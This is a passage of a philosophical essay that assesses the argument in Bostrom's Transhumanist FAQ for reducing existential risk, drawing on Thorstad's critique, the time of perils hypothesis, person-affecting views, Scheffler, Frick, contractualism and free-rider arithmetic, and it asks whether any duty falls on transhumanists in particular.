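In his simple model, every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is

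*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If existential risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries like this one, but at 20% per century it is worth only four.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which includes this century and the expected value of all later ones. The gain is therefore

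*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

With *r* at 20% and *f* at 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18%. The extra 2% chance of a future worth 5*v* is worth 0.1*v*, a tenth of one century's value. Removing this century's risk entirely would gain only *v*. The level of risk makes no difference to these gains, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future.

In this model, with a risk of 20%, reducing it by one percentage point is worth five years, compared with Bostrom's figure of ten million years. A constant risk would have to be about one in ten million per century for humanity to last a billion years on average.

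The value of one century is still large. If ten billion people live in a century, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth as much as a billion whole lives, and cutting it by a millionth is worth ten thousand. Thorstad claims only that reducing existential risk may not be astronomically valuable, not that it is worthless. Whether it is better than fighting poverty then depends on what each costs.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how much this can matter. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the benefits of a $250 billion programme to reduce biological risk by 1%. On the most favourable of their three models, it would cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. But they ignored other dangers, which could kill the people the programme saved from a plague. With a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises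 to between $50 and $200. If the programme also affects only this century's risk, the cost is between $250 and $1,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best work in global health. With a total risk of only 1% per century, the programme would again be cost-effective, at no more than about $50.

### What would restore the astronomical figure

Later centuries could, however, be much better than this one. If each century's value grows in proportion to the time elapsed, and the risk is 20% per century, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5*v*. The value of a civilisation expanding through space in every direction at a constant speed might grow with the cube of time, which would make the cut worth 60.5*v*. Even this is far below Bostrom's figure. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity has about a one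 in five billion chance of lasting another ten thousand years, and settling a supercluster would take far longer.

Reducing risk in every future century would not help much either. If people could somehow cut it by a tenth for all time, they would gain only five-ninths of a century's value.

The astronomical figure comes back if risk is high now but soon falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose that the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, including this one, and that afterwards the future is worth *V*. Most of the gain from reducing this century's risk is then

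*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *V*

The table shows what a 10% cut is worth if the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century:

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the high-risk period lasted two centuries and the later risk were one in ten million, low enough for the billion-year future, the same cut would be worth about 160,000*v*. The period has to be short because people must survive all of it to benefit. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the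 time left.

### Reasons to expect risk to fall

Sagan hoped humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power, and Ord hopes humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen soon or how far it would reduce the risk. Unity, for example, might make a government care about everyone and not only its own citizens. But India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have fewer than seven times as many people to protect as either country does. Thorstad thinks even a twentyfold increase would fall far short of what is needed. He seems to underestimate unity, because a world government would also have no rivals to race against, and some of the worst dangers come from arms races.

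Another argument comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people in the model grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until existential risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the risk comes from new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to divide their resources optimally between consumption and safety. A transhumanist can hardly assume that they will, because the FAQ argues that self-interest supplies too little safety.

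Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at only about one in ten thousand. A colony on Mars would offer much less protection against a hostile superintelligence or a determined group with an engineered virus. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they are thousands of years in the future.

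Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most to transhumanists, that artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period. Bostrom suggests that a singleton, such as a world government, could end war, arms races and free-riding. He adds that it might increase other risks, because no outside competitors would overtake it if it adopted bad policies.

Another, simpler reason to doubt that risk will stay constant is that some dangers come from a transition people go through only once. If the first superintelligence turns out well, later generations will not have to repeat that step. The danger of biotechnology misuse, however, returns every year for as long as many people have access to the tools. Bostrom's estimate in the FAQ, a risk of at least 20% before people can become posthuman, also covers a limited period and is not a rate for every century to come.

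Reducing existential risk may be very valuable even if a safe future is unlikely, and none of this makes one likely. In an online discussion, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis gives reducing existential risk astronomical value on many assumptions, but it matters a good deal which ones. If every century is worth *v*, a one-in-a-million chance of the 160,000*v* gain is worth only 0.16*v*, little more than the simple model gives, while a 1% chance is worth 1,600*v*. Someone who believes that humanity will stay on Earth therefore needs to think that lasting safety is at least a serious possibility, while a much smaller chance is enough for someone who expects trillions of people in space.

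*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. Thorstad calculates that even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long requires an extinction risk below about two in a million per century. But this assumes that the risk is known and constant. If we give a 1% probability to a future in which the risk falls almost to zero, our overall probability of surviving for a billion years is close to 1%, even if survival is hopeless in every other case. Beckstead is right to count this uncertainty in favour of a long future, though it does not show whether 1% is a reasonable figure.

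### Tiny chances of vast value

The largest estimates create a different problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. The Future of Humanity Institute says that if computers can support minds, the future could contain at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Taken at face value, this means that lowering existential risk by more than one part in 10⁴³ is better than definitely saving a billion people. Nobody could ever have evidence of such a small effect. Yet anyone who only multiplies value by probability must choose this reduction over saving the billion, and must change their mind again if someone describes an even larger future.

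If we avoid this problem by ignoring probabilities below some threshold, it makes more sense to apply the threshold to a joint project as a whole than to each person's contribution. Applying it to each person would rule out many worthwhile projects. For example, if a million people could together reduce existential risk by one percentage point, each of them might have only a one in a hundred million chance of making the difference. Each chance would be below the threshold, so no one would act.

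That helps the FAQ's case, because Bostrom asks transhumanists to promote efforts that many people would share, against dangers he considers quite likely. It does not help the case for abandoning an effective hospital for a project with no known effect, because a high probability of disaster is not evidence that a particular person or project can prevent it. The objection therefore defeats the claim that even the slightest reduction in existential risk outweighs every ordinary good, but not the claim that the future is very valuable.

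### People who will never exist

Utilitarians who add up all well-being count it as a loss when a happy person never comes into existence, but many other people do not. The philosopher Jan Narveson favoured making people happy but was neutral about creating happy people. According to a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On this view, most of Bostrom's lost lives are not losses, because the people who would have lived them never exist. Bostrom accepts that a utilitarian with such a view might regard existential risk as very important without putting it above everything else.

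Jonathan Glover's infertility pill makes this neutrality harder to accept. Suppose a pill would make everyone now alive as happy as possible but leave them infertile, so that they became the last generation. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts, 2025) illustrates this with numbers. If everyone takes the pill, each existing person has a well-being of 10. If many refuse, existing people have only 8, but a great many future people live with a well-being of 10. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks taking the pill would make things worse. Since everyone alive would be better off, he concludes that the reason must be the people who could have had good lives.

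Roberts agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that a good life benefits the person who has it. But she points out that people can matter without all their losses mattering. She suggests that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. On this view, a child's avoidable misery counts because the child exists to suffer it, but the loss of a happy life doesn't count against an outcome in which the child is never conceived.

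McMahan thinks this treats the two children unfairly, because if a possible child's future misery is a reason not to create it, a possible child's future happiness should be a reason to create it. Roberts replies that the cases are alike in many ways but differ in the respect she has identified. Her answer is coherent and fits the common belief that people have no duty to have children but do have duties to the children they have.

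Her view has an implication in Glover's case that is very hard to accept. Nobody who exists after everyone takes the pill is worse off, so on her account, the end of humanity cannot be worse than a long and happy future that slightly reduces the present generation's well-being. Roberts notes a difficulty for McMahan's view too. If extinction is the worst thing that could happen, people might have to accept great suffering to avoid it.

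Neither side has a decisive argument. But Roberts's view affects only part of the concern in the FAQ, because existential risk includes more than extinction. People living under a permanent, miserable dictatorship would exist, so their misery would count in full even on that view.

### More suffering than good

Everything so far assumes that future lives would be good. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, because most people think that even present lives are typically worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably make life at least minimally good. But if he is wrong, his figures imply that settling space one second earlier would create 10²⁹ miserable lives.

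A future full of good lives would still contain a great deal of pain. Parfit imagines a huge population whose members are all much better off than we are, although each life contains some intense suffering. If the suffering counted against this outcome and the extra lives counted for nothing, a large enough population of this kind would be worse than the present world. He finds this implication ridiculous and concludes that more suffering does not make an outcome worse when it occurs only because there are extra people whose lives are worth living.

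The more serious worry is that many lives might not be worth living. A transhumanist can reply that technology may let people control the brain circuits responsible for happiness, and so make lives far better than ours. But technology could also make lives far worse. If uploads can copy themselves without limit, they may compete until each has barely enough to survive. A cruel ruler could also create minds just to torment them. Even if an advanced civilisation could give everyone a decent life, as Bostrom argues, it might not do so.

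This objection is especially awkward for anyone who is neutral about creating happy people. If good lives add no value, while miserable lives make an outcome worse, then even a few miserable lives in a long future seem to count in favour of extinction. Defenders of neutrality need to explain why good lives can outweigh bad ones. Total utilitarians avoid this problem, but they need to believe that the future will contain more good than bad.

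Nobody can show that the future will be good. Still, people who survive can try to improve it, whereas extinction is final. That is a good reason to keep going for now, but it fails if people cannot escape a bad future. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes such futures. Anyone worried about suffering should therefore put more effort into preventing permanent tyranny, and perhaps less into ensuring that someone survives however bad the conditions.

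### Premise 3 on modest assumptions

Suppose that humanity never leaves the Earth, that no later century is better than this one, and that existential risk is now 20% per century, with a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.1% after two centuries and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20%. The expected value of the future is then about 68 times the value of the present century, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth about 1.7 times the value of the present century. If suffering made later centuries only half as good as this one on average, the future would still be worth more than thirty times the present century.

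The 10% is a guess, and with no chance of lasting safety, the future is worth only 4*v*, which is still a very large amount of value. Premise 3 therefore holds for anyone who believes that additional good lives make the world better and expects the future to contain more good than suffering. These assumptions do not support Bostrom's further conclusion that utilitarians should devote all their efforts to existential risk, which depends on how much risk those efforts remove. Thorstad allows that more work on existential risk could be quite valuable at present, and sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on reducing it. People who are neutral about creating happy lives have no reason to accept the calculation, and would need other grounds for thinking that extinction is much worse than the deaths it involves.

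## Reasons to prevent extinction that do not count future lives

People who see no gain in creating extra happy lives may still have reasons to prevent extinction. Bostrom gives one in *Transhumanist Values*, where he reasons from what transhumanists want to what they need to achieve it.

### Exploring posthuman life

Bostrom defends the core transhumanist value, exploring posthuman ways of living, by asking what Beethoven or Goethe would be like if they were still alive and healthy. They might have become "rigid old grumps", or they might have reached a maturity we can barely imagine. Since we cannot rule out the second possibility, he thinks we have a reason to find out what lies beyond the human range. That exploration requires humanity to survive and be able to keep developing, so security is a precondition for it.

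That last step is sound, but it gives a reason only to people who already want to explore posthuman life. Someone with no interest in posthuman life will still want to avoid a fatal plague, but not in order to keep a posthuman future possible.

Bostrom suggests that this person may be wrong about their own values. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that your values are the things you would want to want if you were perfectly acquainted with them and thinking as clearly as possible. Many smokers want cigarettes but wish they didn't, so smoking need not be one of their values. On this theory, people can also value something they have never come across. Someone who has never heard music may already be disposed to want it in their life, and posthuman kinds of understanding or pleasure could be values for us now in the same way. Bostrom concludes that people can explore posthuman values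 without giving up the values they have.

This is a good reply to the view that transhumanism must betray human values, but it does not show that everyone has a reason to explore. Bostrom claims only that posthuman values *may* be ours, and Lewis's theory also allows that they are not. Some people might become perfectly acquainted with posthuman life, think about it clearly and still not want to want it, in which case it is not a value for them.

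Acquaintance also poses a difficulty for the test. If only a posthuman mind can fully appreciate posthuman life, the test concerns what we would want after changes that might alter our desires as well as our understanding. Bostrom admits that some posthumans might be too different from us to be the same people, in which case their enthusiasm for posthuman life would be evidence only of their own values.

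He still has a more modest reason, which is to keep the option open. Anyone who is unsure what they would value if they knew more has some reason to want humanity to last long enough to find out, whether or not they call themselves a transhumanist. The strength of this reason depends on how likely they think they are to approve.

Bostrom also says that we may prefer future people to be posthuman because their lives would be more worthwhile. This reason does not require any of us to become posthuman, but it depends on the quality of future lives, so it does not work as a reason that leaves those lives out.

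### People alive now

A disaster that wiped out humanity tomorrow would kill about eight billion people. Reducing the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point would therefore save, on average,

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 people

who are already alive. This calculation makes no assumptions about posthumans or the distant future. The same reason applies to disasters in later centuries, because the people alive at the time will exist and will lose their lives. Even someone with a person-affecting view can accept all of this.

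However, if these deaths are all that matters, extinction is hardly worse than some disasters that humanity could survive. In Parfit's comparison, a war that kills everyone causes only about 1% more deaths than a war that kills 99% of people. If the smaller war were 2% more likely than the larger one, preventing it would save more people on average. The interests of people now alive therefore give little support to the FAQ's distinction between existential and endurable risks.

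They also give no reason to object to an extinction in which nobody dies early. Suppose everyone freely decided to have no children and lived a long and comfortable life. The last generation would suffer only if being the last made their own lives worse.

### Scheffler on being the last

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues in *The Afterlife* that the prospect of humanity's extinction soon after their own deaths would make the lives of people alive today much worse. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks us to imagine that we will each live a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die. He thinks few of us would be indifferent, although we would not be there to see it. A writer for IEET, a technology ethics institute, suspects that a few people might well be indifferent but does not expect to be one of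 them.

In the doomsday case, we may care because people who outlive us die early. Scheffler therefore also considers a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, yet he expects widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Death and the Afterlife*, the book based on his lectures). In the novel, people lose interest even in food, sex and art. According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), part of Scheffler's explanation is that people who take part in a tradition see themselves as custodians of something that should outlast them.

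If he is right, the survival of people we will never meet matters more to our present lives than any belief in our own life after death. Glover's infertility pill would also be a misleading example, because people who really decided to be the last generation would have to live with that knowledge, however happy the pill was supposed to make them.

Scheffler's argument depends on a prediction about how people would react to something that has never happened. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive both scenarios. That seems right about much of life. Friendship and playing the piano could keep their value, although research that needs another century would lose its point.

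Scheffler's argument could also prove too much. Humanity will certainly end at some time, and if each generation's activities got all their value from the next generation, the last generation's activities would be worthless, and so would those of every generation before it. Scheffler can avoid this conclusion by claiming only that many of the things we care about depend on humanity having a reasonably long future.

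One might also object that an extinction nobody foresaw would cause no despair, and that a government could prevent despair by lying about an extinction it did foresee. But a medical researcher wants patients to be cured, so extinction would defeat her purpose even if she died believing that they would be. This is the more persuasive part of Scheffler's case, because it does not depend on how miserable people would be. How much reason it gives us still depends on what people are attached to.

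### Frick on the value of humanity

Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that we have reason to prevent extinction because humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only because it is useful to someone. He points to its unique capacities for complex language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history. The right response to such value is to cherish and protect it, which does not require wanting more of it, so Frick can say that humanity should survive without saying that a larger population is better. He adds that we have reason to want a humanity that flourishes, not one that merely "grimly soldiers on".

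The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, objects that Frick shifts between the value of humans and the value of humanity. We can admire the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting more sphinxes, and it will continue to exist. But humans die, so if respecting their value does not commit us to creating more of them, it seems to permit extinction. She thinks humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old.

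But Frick can accept the comparison with a forest. Someone who wants to preserve a forest has a reason to plant trees, and that reason does not come from the value of each extra tree. Similarly, people could have a reason to create a next generation without thinking that every possible happy person adds value to the world. Finneron-Burns is right that Frick then needs to explain what humanity is beyond the people who belong to it.

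The explanation of humanity's value matters a great deal if machines could take our place. Uploads or artificial intelligences might also be capable of language, reason, art and science. If those abilities are what makes humanity valuable, that value could survive human extinction. Finneron-Burns mentions the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that if artificial minds would live significantly better lives, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. Frick's list of capacities does not rule out this conclusion, though he does not draw it, and the flourishing he has in mind includes relationships between parents and children.

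Finneron-Burns avoids it by defining humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity ends if machines replace us or if a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. To explain why bodies matter, she appeals to a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Which species writes music makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it may matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. That feeling is natural, but relying on it makes the argument depend again on our attachments, which Frick meant to avoid by appealing to final value.

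Even if humanity has final value, we do not know how much people should give up to preserve it. Finneron-Burns points out that the good of humanity and the good of individual humans can conflict, for example if people could avoid extinction only by cutting their consumption so severely that they suffered.

### Debts to past generations

Many people in the past gave up their lives, health or livelihoods to benefit later generations. Kaczmarek and Beard (2020), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that causing our own extinction would wrong these people by making their sacrifices less worthwhile, even if everyone alive agreed to it.

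Their main example is a liver transplant. Jeff will die without one, and a stranger, Michael, gives him part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people will feel that Jeff has wronged Michael. The general principle is that if someone reasonably makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, to enable another person to achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs them by failing to promote that good.

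Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, finds it unclear what we would have to do to realise the full benefits of a sacrifice, and she thinks the argument assumes without support that a person can benefit from coming into existence. She also denies that we can betray a trust we never agreed to. If you give your neighbours a million dollars hoping they will pay for their children's education, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they have not betrayed a trust.

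In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray a trust but may have an adequate excuse, since giving up the kitchen would also be a sacrifice. They treat how worthwhile a past sacrifice was as a matter of degree, so their argument doesn't require a point at which it has paid off. But they accept that nobody can oblige others to make a greater sacrifice than they made themselves. A duty with these limits might count against a casual decision to die out, but it could not require people to ruin their lives for the sake of the dead.

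Finneron-Burns's point about existence is harder to answer. Future people would enjoy most of the further benefits of past sacrifices. If a good life does not benefit someone who would otherwise never have existed, it is hard to see how their absence makes the sacrifice less worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that we are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who helped to prevent nuclear war, although many of us would never have been born if it had happened. They insist that any duty here is owed to the dead, so their readers need not accept a duty to create happy people. That is a real difference, but their argument depends more on the value of future lives than it first appears to.

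*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops a related idea that involves no debt. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had said that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it has been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours are incomplete. Knutzen's main example is science, which people can pursue only over many generations. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years but discovered relativity and quantum mechanics only about a century ago, so the work seems to have barely begun.

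Knutzen thinks that justice cannot explain why humanity should continue. Ending hunger is more urgent than sending another probe into space, but extinction would end hunger too. Knowledge, beauty and friendship are better reasons to continue, because they make life worth living. This view resembles Bostrom's love of exploration but does not require posthumans. However, it gives no reason to continue once humanity's work is finished, and little reason to anyone who does not care whether it is finished.

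### Whom extinction wrongs

Extinction could be a great loss without being a wrong done to anyone. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) examines extinction using contractualism, the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only because of what it would mean for individuals, not because of impersonal values such as the importance of civilisation in itself.

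She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. Millions of possible people would never be born.
2. Civilisation and rational life would disappear.
3. People alive at the time would die or suffer pain.
4. People would suffer psychological trauma.

She accepts only the third and fourth. She rejects the first, arguing that a principle allowing us not to create someone places no burden on that person, who never exists if we follow it. The second appeals to an impersonal value, so Frick's concern for humanity as such cannot show that anyone has been wronged. The distress Scheffler predicts can count because existing people would feel it. She does not rule out the claims of past generations at the start, since she allows that we can wrong people who did exist.

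Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that she has considered burdens but not benefits. They rely on Parfit's argument, in a late paper, that existence can be *good for* a person without being *better for* them than never existing. If we decide not to create someone who would have had a good life, we do not make things worse for them, but we pass up an outcome that would have been good for them. Beard and Kaczmarek think that contractualists could count this as a reason to reject a principle. They also point out that most people think it wrong to create someone whose life would be full of misery, so the effects of being brought into existence can matter morally.

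Finneron-Burns can answer, much as Roberts does, that only the miserable person exists to complain. She also worries that if merely possible people could object, almost everything we do would be wrong, since ordinary choices affect who is born. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest giving the claims of possible people less weight than those of actual people. This would avoid the absurd result, but they do not say how much less. They concede that none of their arguments could force a contractualist to change sides. They seem to be right, because contractualism allows its supporters to recognise the claims of possible people but does not require it.

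On Finneron-Burns's analysis, someone who releases a deadly plague wrongs billions of people. But if everyone freely chose to have no children and was content with that choice, it is hard to see who would be wronged.

### The reasons compared

Three cases in which nobody dies early show how these reasons differ. In painless extinction, everyone chooses to have no children. In replacement, humans die out the same way but leave posthumans behind. In permanent stagnation, contented people live on for as long as the Earth allows but never become posthuman. The table gives the verdict each reason supports on its own.

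| Reason | Condemns painless extinction? | Condemns replacement? | Condemns stagnation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring posthuman life (Bostrom) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interests of people now alive | Only if the prospect distresses them | Only if the prospect distresses them | Only if they miss longer or better lives |
| Dependence of present values on the future (Scheffler) | Yes, if he is right about what we value | Only if posthumans would not carry on what we value | No |
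| Final value of humanity (Frick) | Yes | Unclear, if posthumans have the same capacities | No, if people flourish |
| Debts to past generations (Kaczmarek and Beard) | Yes, if existence can be a benefit | No, if posthumans benefit at least as much | Weakly, if posthumans would benefit more |
| Unfinished projects (Knutzen) | Yes | No, if posthumans continue them | Only if progress stops too early |

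Bostrom rejects some kinds of replacement. In *Transhumanist Values* he imagines someone painlessly killing six billion people and replacing them with six billion similar ones, and says we should strongly resist this because "human beings are not disposable". But he objects to the involuntary deaths, so his objection comes from the interests of the people alive at the time, not from the value of exploration.

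The reasons differ most on stagnation. According to Knutzen, Scheffler's account would allow a culture to stay the same indefinitely, because it is about preserving what people already value. Frick's account could also allow this, as long as people flourished. Only Bostrom's reason implies that a contented human future is objectionable simply because nobody in it becomes posthuman, and it applies only to people who would want the chance to become posthuman.

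## From a valuable future to a moral duty, and why it falls on transhumanists

Even if one of these reasons shows that extinction would be much worse than the deaths it involved, it doesn't settle who has to act. In the FAQ, Bostrom goes straight from the free-rider problem to the duty that transhumanists "recognize". The free-rider problem helps to explain why people neglect existential risk, but it isn't enough to establish a duty to reduce it.

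### The arithmetic of a public good

Suppose that an effort costing $1,000 lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion. To compare the cost with the benefit, we need a money value for small reductions in the risk of death. Government economists estimate this from what people pay for things like smoke alarms, or from how much extra they earn for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million per life in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. At a round $10 million, the effort is worth

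10⁻¹² × $10,000,000 = $0.00001

to the person who pays for it, or a thousandth of a cent. To eight billion people it is worth

8,000,000,000 × $0.00001 = $80,000

The effort does eighty times as much good as it costs, yet no purely self-interested person would pay for it. The contributor can't recover her money from the others, since they are safer whether they pay or not. The effort would be worthwhile even if a life were valued at much less than $10 million. People in poor countries can't afford to pay as much for their safety, but any average value above $125,000 per life would be enough.

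If each of eight billion people paid $125, the world could fund a billion such efforts. If they all worked as well as the first, they would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and each person would gain safety worth $10,000. Everyone would be better off, but each person would do better still by keeping the $125 and letting the others pay.

The free-rider problem is less of an excuse for large countries. Shulman and Thornley consider a decade of American spending on vaccines, detection of new pathogens, nuclear security and AI safety, costing less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. On average this would save 181,500 American lives, which they value at $646 billion even with the lowest official value of a life and a steep discount for the delay. The 0.1 points is their judgement, not a measurement,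 but on their other assumptions the programme would still pay for itself if the reduction were about 0.06 points. Since these figures exclude all benefits to foreigners, free riding between countries can't be the whole reason the United States spends too little. Free riding becomes a problem again for more expensive projects. If the same reduction cost $1 trillion, the United States would spend more than it gained, though a coalition of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it spent.

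All this explains why people do too little. It does not follow that anyone acts wrongly by doing nothing.

### Three premises that would complete the argument

A duty of beneficence could fill the gap. Under this duty, people should help others when they can do a great deal of good with only moderate sacrifice. An effort worth eighty times its cost seems to qualify. But reducing existential risk is only one way to fulfil the duty. A doctor who spends her holidays treating malaria could reasonably say that she has done her part. The rich also have to do more than the poor, and people who are in no position to help don't have to do anything.

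Fairness would produce a more definite duty. Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, describes a free rider as someone who doesn't pay for the public goods she consumes. If that is unfair to those who do pay, each person owes a share of the cost and no more. The share might be small, since Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $120 a year per American. But fairness normally requires a contribution only when other people are already contributing. If my neighbours have paid for a flood wall and I haven't, I am taking advantage of them, but I can't be if nobody has started building one. In 2003 hardly anyone had started work on existential risk.

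Bostrom wrote in 2002 that ideally an institution would let everyone share the cost and responsibility fairly. If that proves impossible, he added, the world should still try for a system that provides close to the right amount of safety. So he seems to treat fairness as a good way to divide the work rather than the reason to do it.

The remaining candidate is a duty not to impose serious risks on others without good reason. In the reverse of the worked case, a researcher whose experiment raises the chance of extinction by one in a trillion bears a thousandth of a cent of the expected harm herself and imposes about $80,000 of it on everyone else. If she thinks only of herself, almost any profit will persuade her to go ahead. This duty is stricter than beneficence, because most people think it worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them, and a reckless researcher can't make up for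 it by giving to charity. However, it cannot forbid every risk, or nobody could drive a car. Its defenders have to say how large a risk is too large, and how far benefits to the people endangered can justify a risk. They can't rely on compensating the victims, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

Cullity's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Free Rider Problem*, separates resource contribution cases from constraint cases. Paying for an asteroid survey is a contribution, while calling off a dangerous experiment is a constraint. The FAQ's duty has to cover both. Beneficence and fairness better explain why people should contribute, and the rule against imposing risk better explains why they should accept constraints, so Bostrom probably needs more than one moral premise.

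### Why transhumanists in particular

None of these premises is about transhumanists in particular. At least five explanations could be given for why the duty might fall on them, and it helps to test each against two hypothetical people. One is a transhumanist who writes essays praising life extension and uploading but has never worked in a laboratory. The other is an engineer who builds advanced AI systems and has no interest in becoming posthuman.

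Perhaps the duty binds everyone, and transhumanists merely acknowledge it. This reading fits the word "recognize" and the public-good argument, since everyone benefits from safety. The essayist and the engineer then have the same duty as a farmer or a nurse, depending on what each can do. The only difference is that the essayist accepts the argument, so he has no excuse and fails by his own standards if he does nothing, whereas someone who has never heard of existential risk may be blamelessly ignorant.

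Alternatively, the duty could rest on the principle that people who promote a hazard are responsible for it. This extends the rule against imposing risk from those who create a danger to those who encourage it. It applies most strongly to the engineers who build the technology, whatever they think of transhumanism. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom says that a country that develops a hazardous technology like the assembler without sufficient regulation commits an act of aggression, because it endangers everyone else.

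The essayist's responsibility is smaller and harder to assess, because any harm also depends on other people's decisions. He shares some of the blame if his essays persuade investors to fund reckless work, but bears little if nobody reads them or he writes only about ageing. The movement as a whole can't disclaim responsibility so easily, since Bostrom's FAQ defines it partly by its support for developing powerful technologies and making them widely available. But this explains only the duty to reduce man-made risks, since promoting technology doesn't create natural ones such as asteroid impacts.

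A third explanation is that transhumanists' own goals require it. Bostrom calls working to prevent disasters "an essential part of the transhumanist agenda", and nobody can become posthuman if humanity goes extinct. This gives the essayist a reason to act, but not the engineer. The essayist could also escape the duty by giving up transhumanism, whereas people usually can't escape a moral duty by giving up a goal. Nor does his goal solve the free-rider problem. For a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk to be worth $1,000 to him, he would have to value a posthuman future at a quadrillion dollars. The shared goal does give transhumanists a reason to organise, much as birdwatchers pay subscriptions to a society that protects wetlands.

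Relevant knowledge can also create a special duty. A doctor on an aeroplane ought to help a sick passenger, while the other passengers have no such duty because they wouldn't know what to do. In 2003 transhumanists had some claim to relevant knowledge about existential risk. Bostrom wrote that surprisingly little work had been done on the subject, and Beard and Torres (2024), in a history of the field, describe its first phase as building on an explicitly transhumanist and "techno-utopian" worldview. They trace later phases to effective altruism and to disciplines such as disaster studies and environmental science, so the knowledge has spread well beyond the movement, and the biologists who warned about mirror life could recognise the danger without transhumanism.

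On this account, the engineer should test her systems and report the faults that only she can notice. The essayist should treat the dangers as carefully as the benefits. Since the FAQ calls for greater public awareness, he might even fulfil his duty by writing essays, provided he understands the subject.

Finally, transhumanists may owe more because they expect to gain more. Someone who hopes to live for ten thousand years has more to lose than someone who expects to live for eighty. This barely strengthens the argument from self-interest, because even if the essayist values his life a hundred times as highly as other people do, the $1,000 effort is worth only a tenth of a cent to him. The claim must therefore be that fairness requires those who gain most to contribute most. But it seems harsh to ask more of the essayist because of a hope that may come to nothing, when the engineer already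 earns a salary from the technology. Bostrom concedes that the greatest advantages of new technology go at first to people with the resources and skills to use it. That is a reason to ask more of rich early users, many of whom will never have heard of transhumanism.

Transhumanists' goals explain why the duty would fall on them, but not why it is moral. The universal duty is a moral one, but it applies to everyone. The most defensible position is that everyone has a modest duty to help and that people who create or promote a danger have a much stricter one. On this view the engineer has the stricter duty, although Bostrom's sentence is not about her.

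### Maxipok

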